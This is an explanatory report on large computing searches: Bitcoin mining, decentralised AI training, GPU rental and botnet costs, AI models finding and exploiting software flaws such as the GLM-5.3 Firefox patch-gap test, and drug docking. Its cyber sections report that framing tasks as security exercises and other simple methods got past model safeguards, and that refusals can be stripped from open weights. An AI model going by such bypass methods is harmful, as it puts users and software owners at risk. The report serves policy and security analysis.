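Bitcoin's miners carry out a much larger search, though what they find is useless outside Bitcoin. The currency's shared ledger grows by one block of transactions about every ten minutes, and miners compete to add the next one:

1. A miner gathers recent transactions into a block. Its short header includes the hash of the previous block and a number the miner can change freely.
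2. The mining chip puts the header through the hash function SHA-256 twice, which produces a 256-bit number.
3. If that number is below a target set by the network's rules, the miner publishes the block and earns 3.125 bitcoins plus fees. Otherwise the chip changes the free number and tries again.

No known method finds a valid Bitcoin block much faster than guessing, though checking one takes a single calculation. To rewrite the ledger, an attacker would have to redo the search faster than everyone else combined.

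Every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the target so that blocks keep arriving about ten minutes apart. It expresses the target as a "difficulty", from which anyone can estimate the network's speed:

hashes per second = difficulty × 2^32 / seconds per block

Between 14 and 27 November 2026, Bitcoin's mining difficulty was 134.82 trillion and blocks arrived every 9 minutes 18 seconds, according to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026). These figures imply 1.04 × 10^21 hashes a second. The difficulty then rose by 7.61%, so miners now need about 6 × 10^23 hashes to find a block, roughly 2^79.

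Lopp's *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?* points out that the network's hashrate is an estimate because miners don't report their speed. Luck alone shifts a two-week estimate by about 2 percent and a one-day estimate by about 8 percent. The weekly average first reached 10^21 hashes per second in September 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin’s 7D Hashrate Hits 1 ZH/s Milestone* (2025). Mining difficulty peaked in October 2025, fell by about 20 percent by mid-June 2026, and then recovered most of the loss, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026).

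The hash rate was probably falling again in early December. *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* (Belov, 2026) gives a forecast that difficulty would next fall by 6.6 percent, which implies about 0.97 × 10^21 hashes a second.

Belov's figures for two mining machines also give a rough range for the network's power use. The newer model uses 13.5 joules per trillion hashes and the older one uses 23. At November's hash rate, the network would draw 14 gigawatts if every machine were the newer model and 24 if every machine were the older one, or 11 to 19 times the power of the computing equipment at Colossus 2. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since the older machine loses about a dollar a day when electricity costs five cents a kilowatt-hour, and many owners will have switched theirs off.

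### Who controls the mining

*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) estimates that in mid-2026 the United States had 36.7 percent of the network's speed, Russia 17.2 percent and China 12.2 percent, even though China's government banned mining in 2021. Some states also mine bitcoins themselves. Venezuela's government runs most of the country's mining, and Iran used subsidised electricity to earn bitcoins as a way around sanctions. Iran's rate fell from about 9 × 10^18 hashes a second to 2 × 10^18 after American and Israeli strikes damaged its energy supply in February 2026.

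Mining is more concentrated by pool than by country. A pool distributes work to thousands of miners and divides the rewards, so that each earns a steady income instead of waiting years to find a block. In 2025 the two largest pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together found roughly half of all blocks. They could in principle have combined to interfere with the ledger, but pools mostly don't own the machines, and miners can move to another pool within minutes.

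### Why miners cannot break keys or train AI

A state that seized every Bitcoin mining machine in its territory would get very little computing power it could use for anything but mining. Engineers wire the steps of SHA-256 permanently into a mining chip and repeat that circuit many times, so the chip can't load another program. It takes a block header, varies one number in it, hashes the result twice and returns only the numbers that produce a hash below a set target.

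A Bitcoin mining chip has no circuits for the steps needed to test an AES key. It also lacks the multipliers and the large memory needed to train an AI model. The network would not help much even against SHA-256 itself. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash takes about 2^128 attempts, far too many even at the network's present rate, and the chips discard nearly all the hashes that such a search would have to compare.

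The sites are easier to reuse than the chips. Philpot reports that listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. After cooling and other overheads, all 14 gigawatts would run 11 to 14 million H100-equivalents if the AI chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, compared with the 15.7 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide in late 2025. Some sites would be unsuitable because miners often get cheap electricity by agreeing to switch off when the grid is short of power, and few AI customers would accept such interruptions.

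### Moving AI training onto the internet

Folding@home and Bitcoin both work well on scattered machines because each computer can run for a long time without exchanging data with the others. A volunteer's PC spends between tens of minutes and a few days on one Folding@home work unit, and a Bitcoin miner needs little more than a new header after each block. By contrast, the chips in ordinary AI training combine their updates to the model after every step, often more than once a second.

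According to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, links between servers in an AI cluster carry tens of gigabytes a second, with delays of a few microseconds. Internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, with delays of tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The table shows how long it would take to send one full set of corrections for a model with 72 billion parameters, which is 288 gigabytes at 32 bits per parameter.

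| Link | Speed | Time for 288 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Between nodes in LineShine | 200 gigabytes a second | 1.4 seconds |
| Between servers in an AI cluster | 30 gigabytes a second | 10 seconds |
| Good internet upload | 110 megabits a second | 5.8 hours |
| Typical home upload | 60 megabits a second | 10.7 hours |

Developers have found two main ways round this. One is to communicate less often and send less each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest model trained over the internet by March 2026. Up to 20 participants at a time each trained a full copy of the model alone for 20 minutes. From every block of 4,096 corrections, each participant then sent only the 64 largest, rounded to two bits each, and carried what it had left out into the next round. This made the message 146 times smaller. A program checked whether each contribution improved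 the model, so strangers could join without anyone having to trust them, and a cryptocurrency system paid them.

Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging updates took only 70 seconds per round, with downloads limited to 500 megabits a second. These figures seem inconsistent, because each compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, and downloading 19 of them at that speed would take about ten minutes. The limit may have applied to each GPU separately, in which case the participants had much faster connections than most homes.

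They certainly had better hardware. Each needed at least eight NVIDIA B200s, which cost about $76 an hour to rent. The settings imply that the run used an average of 135 such GPUs for around 80 days.

Avraham and colleagues used the other approach, dividing the model itself. In their Pluralis-8B run, each machine held one of seven consecutive groups of layers and passed compressed results to the next. A GPU too small for the whole model could take part, and no participant had a complete copy. The run lasted 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. Their owners joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run processed 63 percent as much text per unit of computing power as H100s in a data centre. By that comparison, about 25 H100s in one room could have matched the whole network.

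The table compares four runs. The operation counts use a standard approximation, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Run | Reported | Parameters, billions | Tokens, trillions | Operations | MMLU score, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 | 1.0 | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 |
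| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 | 1.2 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 2.6 × 10^22 | not given |

Consilience 40B did not do measurably better on MMLU than guessing, which gives 25 percent. *The Next Phase of Psyche*, by its developer Nous Research, presents the run mainly as proof that training over the internet works at that size. Covenant-72B narrowly beat Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6 percent, but Llama 2 dates from 2023. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 2,000 times as many operations as training Covenant-72B.

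### How far decentralised training can grow

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will. It thinks the technical problems can be solved, but that gathering enough computers will be harder.

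Epoch AI uses the two networks described above to estimate how far decentralised training could grow. A network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's machines and buildings are worth about $30 billion, which would pay for a gigawatt AI site and a training run of about 3 × 10^27 operations, three times as many as GPT-6 Astra's. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

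The lower benchmark is unreliable because it depends on taking Folding@home's figure of 2.4 exaflop/s at face value. The upper one depends on someone being willing to pay. Miners bought $30 billion of equipment because the Bitcoin protocol pays for every successful guess, whereas a decentralised AI network has to find customers for its model or persuade investors that it will find them.

Adding participants also reduces the benefit of each one, because copies of the model that train separately diverge. In the experiments Epoch AI cites, going from one participant to eight hurt training as much as a 1.5-fold cut in computing would. If that pattern held for 10,000 participants, reaching the same result would take six times the work.

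The records so far don't show 20-fold growth continuing. Covenant-72B used only 1.6 times as much computing as Consilience 40B. One larger run could change that. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network behind Covenant-72B was planning to train a model with a trillion parameters.

Some parts of AI development are easier to distribute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Machines can generate these attempts independently, and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 scattered machines to do so. An owner of large data centres can also split a training run among them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but such a run needs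 a very rich company with its own sites rather than volunteers.

Which form of distributed training succeeds matters to regulators. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governments can easily detect centralised training and that only a few organisations can do it. Governments could still detect training across a dozen linked data centres, but not across several hundred gaming PCs. At present, however, networks of that size can train only models far behind the frontier.

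### What rented GPUs cost

Renting is a much simpler way for a small group to get computing power than recruiting volunteers. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Newer chips cost more, at $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300 in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

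A B200 does about 2.3 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, so at these prices the H100 is better value for work that fits in its memory, but the two price measures may not be strictly comparable. Demand for the newer chips is also rising. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* ("B200 spot rental price in November up 28 percent on half a year earlier") cites data from the research firm Silicon Data for the price increase.

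The table uses the $2.74 price and assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of peak speed.

| Budget | H100-hours | H100s for 30 days | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 3,650 | 5 | 5 × 10^21 |
| $1 million | 365,000 | 507 | 5 × 10^23 |
| $100 million | 36.5 million | 50,700 | 5 × 10^25 |

A hobbyist or a small gang can run open-weight models around the clock on five chips for a month for $10,000. A million dollars pays for about as much computing as Covenant-72B took. Renting 25 H100s, which could have matched the Pluralis-8B network, would have cost about $66,000 for the 40 days. Decentralised training has therefore not yet given anyone more computing than a modest company can rent. Its advantages are that no cloud provider can refuse the customer and, in the Pluralis design, that no participant can take the model.

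A hundred million dollars would rent 50,700 H100s for a month, with more combined 8-bit speed than El Capitan. At 60 teraflop/s per chip, their 64-bit peak would be 3 exaflop/s, slightly above El Capitan's. The month's computation would still be about one-eighteenth of what was used to train GPT-6 Astra. Finding that many chips in one place at short notice would be difficult, and an order that large would attract attention. A buyer whose work splits into independent tasks could spread it over many providers.

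### Stolen computing time

Criminals also steal computing, but the known thefts, though large for the victims, are small compared with a commercial cluster. In 2024 a Nebraska man pleaded guilty to defrauding two cloud providers of more than $3.5 million of computing, which he used to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. At October's price, $3.5 million would rent 1.3 million H100-hours, or about 1,800 chips for a month. A provider would probably notice the loss of that many scarce GPUs much sooner.

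Botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, can contain far more machines. In 2018 the security company Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 machines in the Smominru botnet, which also mined cryptocurrency. If each had four processor cores with the low speed that Folding@home assumes, together they could do about 27 petaflop/s of 32-bit arithmetic. Around 400 H100s have the same peak speed, and renting them would cost about $26,000 a day.

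Larger counts are weaker evidence of computing power. The US Justice Department linked more than 19 million internet addresses to the 911 S5 botnet when it shut the network down in 2024, but one computer can use several addresses over time. The botnet's operators also had little reason to use the computers' processors, because they were selling access to the internet connections to other criminals who wanted to hide their location.

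A botnet's operator could divide a list of passwords or keys among the machines, but would find it far harder to train a large AI model on them than Pluralis did. Pluralis's volunteers had suitable GPUs and chose to leave them running. Most infected office computers have neither a powerful GPU nor enough memory for a useful share of the model, and heavy use would slow them enough for their owners to notice.

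## Searching for software flaws with AI models

A group that rents a few dozen GPUs cannot train a leading AI model, but it can run one and use it to look for security flaws in other people's programs. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the programmers meant to prevent, such as reading a user's files. An exploit is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities.

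Finding software flaws requires a search because a web browser has millions of lines of code, nearly all of them harmless. Older automatic tools feed a program millions of random inputs and record which ones crash it. For these tools, N is huge and c is tiny in the formula work = N × c / s. A human expert reads the code and tests only a few suspected flaws, which makes s very large, but such experts are scarce. An AI model trained on code can also identify suspected flaws and test them by running the program, and its owner can run thousands of copies.

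### Training once, searching many times

A developer trains the model once, and each search then costs only the computing needed to run it. If T is the cost of training, n the number of searches and r the cost of running one,

average cost per search = T / n + r

The Logjam attack had the same structure: one enormous computation for each prime, then a small one for each connection.

T is far larger than r. The Firefox searches described below cost about $1,000 each, which buys roughly 10^21 operations on chips running at 40 percent of peak speed. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 800,000 times as many operations as one search. A company that trains its own model has to recover the training cost from all its customers, most of whom want something other than security research. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only r.

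### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The company's researchers describe it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without human help. Anthropic instead gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing and promised them up to $100 million in usage credits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

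By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February. The comparison suggests that a better model finds many more vulnerabilities, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

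Outsiders cannot check most of these results yet, because researchers by convention keep a new vulnerability secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch (a corrected version) becomes available. Anthropic was more open about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. The table covers the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, but the last two rows also use ratings by maintainers and outside experts.

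| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview proposed | 6,202 |
| Experts had checked | 1,752 |
| Experts found genuine | 1,587 |
| Experts agreed were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

About a tenth of the checked candidates were false alarms, and nearly a third of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated. That is a good success rate for a search tool, but someone still has to examine every candidate. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

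### GLM-5.3 and six versions of Firefox

Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview because it kept the weights. The Beijing company Z.ai instead let anyone download the weights of its own strong hacking model, GLM-5.3. In August it gave selected security partners access first and delayed the public release of the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

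In October Epoch AI tested what an attacker with little skill or money could do with the model. The test concerned the "patch gap", the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public source code before it ships the version containing them. It describes them there as ordinary improvements, but a reader who recognises one as a security fix learns where the current version is weak.

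According to Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade report *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* ("Open model turns patches into exploits"), the researchers gave GLM-5.3 one version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and then left it to work alone. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that sent the attacker a file from the computer of anyone who opened the page. Everything ran offline, against the researchers' own copies of the browser.

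GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 at commercial prices for running the model. The researchers allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest took about 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early experiments and building a realistic test environment. An attacker starting from nothing would have some of the same expenses, though much of that spending would not recur with the next version. Real attackers might also skip the test's safety measures.

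Against the newest versions of Firefox, the model needed an unreported vulnerability in addition to the published fixes, and it found the same one in every attempt. The researchers told Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Mozilla had already searched the browser with Mythos Preview in the spring, so either that model missed the flaw or it entered the code later.

The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser after about $100,000 of computing, enough to pay for a hundred successful attacks at the Firefox price. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger model might have worked, and they do not conclude that Chrome is safer. Still, the failure is a reason not to assume that breaking into any major program costs only $1,000.

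No provider's safeguards interrupted the work, including Z.ai's. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, which a real attacker could also do. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated misuse attempts. Fasano's team works for Anthropic, which sells a rival closed model, but Epoch AI's experience is consistent with the paper's finding. Stronger safeguards at Z.ai would have made little difference, because people who run the weights on their own hardware can remove a model's refusals.

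### What a large cluster adds

At an assumed $2.50 an hour, slightly below October's rental price, $1,000 buys 400 hours on one H100. At the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, that comes to

400 × 3,600 × 1.98 × 10^15 ≈ 2.9 × 10^21 operations

A cluster doing 10^21 such operations a second performs the same amount in about three seconds. The true figure is probably lower, since the $1,000 includes the provider's other costs and any profit.

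The cluster could not finish a search in three seconds, however, because the model tests one idea, reads the result and then chooses the next, so most of its steps have to happen in order. A search that takes 400 H100-hours uses about eight chips if it runs for 48 hours, or 33 if it runs for 12. An owner of half a million chips can run more searches at once but can't make each one much faster.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents | $1,000 searches a day |
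|---|---|---|
| Rented for about $18,000 a month | 10 | 0.6 |
| Rented for about $900,000 a month | 500 | 30 |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 2,600 |
| Cluster doing 10^21 8-bit operations a second | 505,000 | 30,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 89,000 |

The cluster in the fourth row could have between 15,000 and 60,000 searches in progress at any moment. Few programs are as widely used as Firefox, so its owner would soon run out of valuable new targets and start repeating searches on old ones. Repeating is useful when success depends partly on luck. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

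1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of finding a flaw, ten attempts have a 1 percent chance of success and 3,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance. A searcher with enough money for thousands of attempts can therefore find flaws that a searcher with money for only a few is very unlikely to find.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that p is above zero. Copies of the same model may all search the same places, and GLM-5.3 found the same unreported Firefox flaw every time, which suggests that they do. If the model cannot complete a necessary step, p is zero and adding copies will not help. The failure against Chrome fits either explanation. A few more attempts would not tell them apart, since a search with a 5 percent chance of success still fails ten times in a row 60 percent of the time.

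Owning a large cluster does not give an actor exclusive use of the flaws found with it. Almost anyone can afford a thousand-dollar search, and a small group could happen on the same flaw.

### How far open-weight models trail

Large developers also get strong models earlier. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

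The two ends of AISI's range come from different tests. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The longer test simulated a company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has few such networks.

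Other evaluators reached similar figures. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an Epoch AI index that combines several security benchmarks. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on a newer open-weight model from another Beijing company, Moonshot AI.

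| Evaluator and date | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 |
| AISI, July, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 (August) | Best of early 2026 | 6–7 |
| AISI, December, simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 5 |

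The lag seems to be longer in security than in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models overall. The security lag may be longer because Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, as Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, citing the company's announcement. The model evidently kept much of that ability. It refused none of AISI's tasks, and on one of the new networks it completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, compared with two for Mythos 5.

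Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that a successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 on average for each success. The test networks had no staff watching for intruders, so the price is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a well-defended company.

GLM-5.2 came out only about two months after Mythos Preview, but CAISI scored it at 21 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in building exploits for known flaws. Defenders who had Mythos Preview that summer therefore had a much bigger advantage than a four-month lag suggests.

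The evaluators disagree about when open-weight models caught up with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models with similar abilities "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both can be right if GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits, as the Firefox test confirms, but does so less often than Mythos Preview or against easier targets. In that case, the first group of defenders had a head start over the public of nearly five months in building complete exploits, and somewhat longer in the full range of Mythos Preview's ability.

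### Wider access and a continuing lead

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown offered a general explanation for this pattern in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better chips and training methods make it cheaper each year to train a model of any given ability, so more developers can afford to reach that level (the access effect). The richest developers can combine the same improvements with much bigger budgets and reach new levels first (the performance effect). Capabilities therefore spread widely while the leaders stay ahead, and their head start gives everyone else time to prepare defences.

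A simple calculation shows what sort of delay to expect. Call the product of a developer's computing and the efficiency of its methods its effective compute. Suppose every developer's effective compute grows by a factor g each year. One with a budget k times smaller than the leader's then reaches each level later by

lag in years = log k / log g

If computing keeps growing fourfold a year and efficiency triples each year, effective computing grows twelvefold a year (g = 12), and a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing is 11 months behind. Lags of four to seven months would mean that the best open-weight developers have between a quarter and a little under half of the leaders' computing.

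The real difference in hardware is probably larger, given China's small share of the world's AI computing. But Chinese developers can reduce the lag without better hardware by learning from published methods and by training their models on the answers of stronger ones.

The 2026 cases support the performance effect. Anthropic, which uses a million or more H100-equivalents, was the first to build complete exploits with a model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since completed the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, according to Martin, while Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro could not. But Anthropic and OpenAI also have more specialists and more data than their rivals, so the cases don't prove that computing alone put them ahead.

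Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reports that Z.ai had trained the model on security tasks. A smaller developer can apparently lead in a narrow skill by concentrating on it. However, GLM-5.3 was still behind the same two models on ExploitBench, which is closer to what an attacker needs.

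Access widened faster than high training costs would suggest. Very few developers can afford to train a model like GLM-5.3, but once one of them publishes the weights, others can use the model without training their own. Prices for running models have also fallen. In AISI's tests, a task that cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 cost $6.12 with GLM-5.2. A different set of tasks cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are list prices, so they reflect profit margins and competition as well as efficiency.

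Memory still limits who can run the largest open-weight models privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill the memory of 38 H100s. Renting that many costs about $95 an hour. Most small users will instead pay a company that shares one copy among many customers, and that company can at least see what they are doing. A commentary in Lawfare urges governments to put less effort into export bans and to prepare for a time when everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That time has not come, but in 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer GPUs lagged the best models by a year or less. If the same holds for security work, a desktop computer could run something like Mythos 5 by mid-2027.

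### Whether more computing helps defenders or attackers

Defenders have advantages in this search. They can examine a program before releasing it, when attackers have no copy. One correction protects every user, and a program contains a limited number of flaws. The companies with the largest clusters, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also write or run much of the software that people depend on, so they have both the means and a reason to search it thoroughly. Anthropic expects this to lead eventually to much less hacking.

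Defenders have to search very thoroughly, though, because an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has 300 flaws and defenders fix 297, an attacker with an even chance of finding each of the other three has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If an attack needs two flaws together, the chance falls to 50 percent. Browsers have several layers of protection for this reason. It is also why closing the one unreported flaw in Firefox 159.0 should make later attacks harder, even though fixes still appear in public before users receive them.

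The main objection to the optimistic view is that finding a flaw protects no one until the patch is installed. Only 14 percent of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May had patches. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a lower rate when less serious flaws are included, with 97 fixed out of 1,596 reported. Both figures are early and somewhat too low, because maintainers were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period and some fix flaws without announcing it. But Anthropic accepts that part of the delay comes from a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, and using a bigger cluster to find more flaws would only lengthen their queue.

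Computing can also help with patching, at least inside a company. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were correcting their own code, so they did not first have to persuade a volunteer maintainer to read a report. Large, well-organised defenders may therefore gain a lot from AI searches while volunteer projects fall further behind.

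Even a finished patch takes time to reach people. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a fix waits a week for the next release, an attacker who can turn it into an exploit in 12 hours has six and a half days to use it. Cornelißen notes that router and phone updates often take weeks or months, which gives attackers far more time. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them sooner. Secrecy will help less as models improve, because Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a patch changed in Windows, whose source code is not public.

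Each flaw that defenders find through Glasswing leads to a patch, and attackers can study a published patch to learn how to exploit users who have not installed it. A large defensive search could therefore leave those users worse off for a time unless updates are also installed faster. Not searching would be worse in the long run, because open-weight models can increasingly find the same flaws without a patch.

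Evidence from real attacks is thin. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase by September in the use of previously unknown flaws, and thinks criminals have little need for them while years-old flaws still work. A wave of critical disclosures known as "Black October" followed a month later. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the moment when AI's security risks began to materialise. However, disclosures measure how many flaws are reported, many of them by defenders, rather than how many are used in attacks.

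Open-weight models have already helped both attackers and defenders. The security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones during 2027. Organisations that take months to install updates have until roughly then to speed up.

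## Searching for molecules on large and small machines

A searcher can check a suspected software flaw by running the program, but a computer can only predict how a promising molecule will perform in the tests it must pass, first in a test tube, then in living cells and finally in patients. Two published searches used machines of very different sizes. In 2020 a team at Oak Ridge used Summit, then the fastest supercomputer in the United States, to score more than a billion compounds as possible COVID-19 drugs. In a misuse test published in 2022, a drug-discovery company used its software to list about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours on its own server.

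### A billion compounds on Summit

The Oak Ridge team targeted the main protease, the enzyme that cuts the coronavirus's proteins to size. A small molecule lodged in the enzyme's active site can stop the cutting, and the virus then can't reproduce. The team searched a catalogue of 1.37 billion compounds that the supplier Enamine could make to order.

The team used a method called docking, which Rogers, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *SARS-CoV2 billion-compound docking*, describe in detail:

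1. Represent the active site as a rigid grid that records how strongly each point attracts or repels different kinds of atom.
2. Turn and bend a compound inside the grid to find the position with the lowest estimated energy. Repeat this to get 20 possible positions.
3. Score the best positions by their estimated binding energy, then score them again with two machine-learning models.
4. Sort the whole catalogue by score and send the top compounds to a laboratory.

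Glaser, Vermaas and colleagues (2021) report in *High-throughput virtual laboratory for drug discovery using massive datasets* that 27,612 GPUs docked an average of 19,028 compounds a second. Each GPU spent about 1.5 seconds on each compound, and the catalogue took about 20 hours. The team then repeated the search with a second structure of the same enzyme. The speed also depended on software, since the full procedure would have taken 43 days on Summit before the team rewrote the docking and sorting programs for GPUs.

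*Structure-Based Virtual Screening and Data Analytics on Summit for COVID-19* (Glaser, 2021) shows that the docking program used less than a tenth of each GPU's peak speed of about 15.7 teraflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic. The search therefore took at most 3 × 10^21 operations, only about as many as one of the $1,000 attacks on Firefox, though the Firefox estimate assumed faster 8-bit arithmetic. Repeating the search on rented H100s would cost about $380,000 if each H100 does this work four times as fast as one of Summit's GPUs.

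Docking also scores each compound separately, so it hardly needs a supercomputer's network. Rogers and colleagues ran two of their later searches, against other viral proteins, on Google's cloud. In a Google case study, another team used 80,000 rented processor cores to score more than a billion compounds in five days. At one cent per core-hour, that run would cost about $100,000.

### How many candidates worked

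Glaser reports that Oak Ridge bought and tested 323 of the compounds its search had ranked highly, but does not give the number that worked. The best evidence therefore comes from similar searches for drugs against the same enzyme.

*Non-covalent SARS-CoV-2 Mpro inhibitors developed from in silico screen hits* (Rossetti, Ossorio and colleagues, 2022) describes two other searches, each of more than a billion compounds, from which 486 candidates were made and tested. Only five reduced the activity of the enzyme, Mpro, by at least a quarter. Three seemed to damage proteins in general, which would make them useless as drugs. The other two, which were closely related, blocked the enzyme properly but weakly.

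Two smaller efforts had higher success rates. *Ultralarge Virtual Screening Identifies SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitors with Broad-Spectrum Activity* reports three inhibitors among 100 compounds chosen by docking 235 million. In *Hit Expansion of a Noncovalent SARS-CoV-2 Main Protease Inhibitor*, Glaser, Sedova and colleagues (2022) started from a known inhibitor and searched Enamine's catalogue for structurally similar molecules.

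| Search | Compounds searched | Tested | Held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docking on Summit | 1.37 billion | 323 | not reported |
| Docking on rented cores | over 1 billion | 478 | 0 |
| Docking guided by a neural network | 1.3 billion | 8 | 2 |
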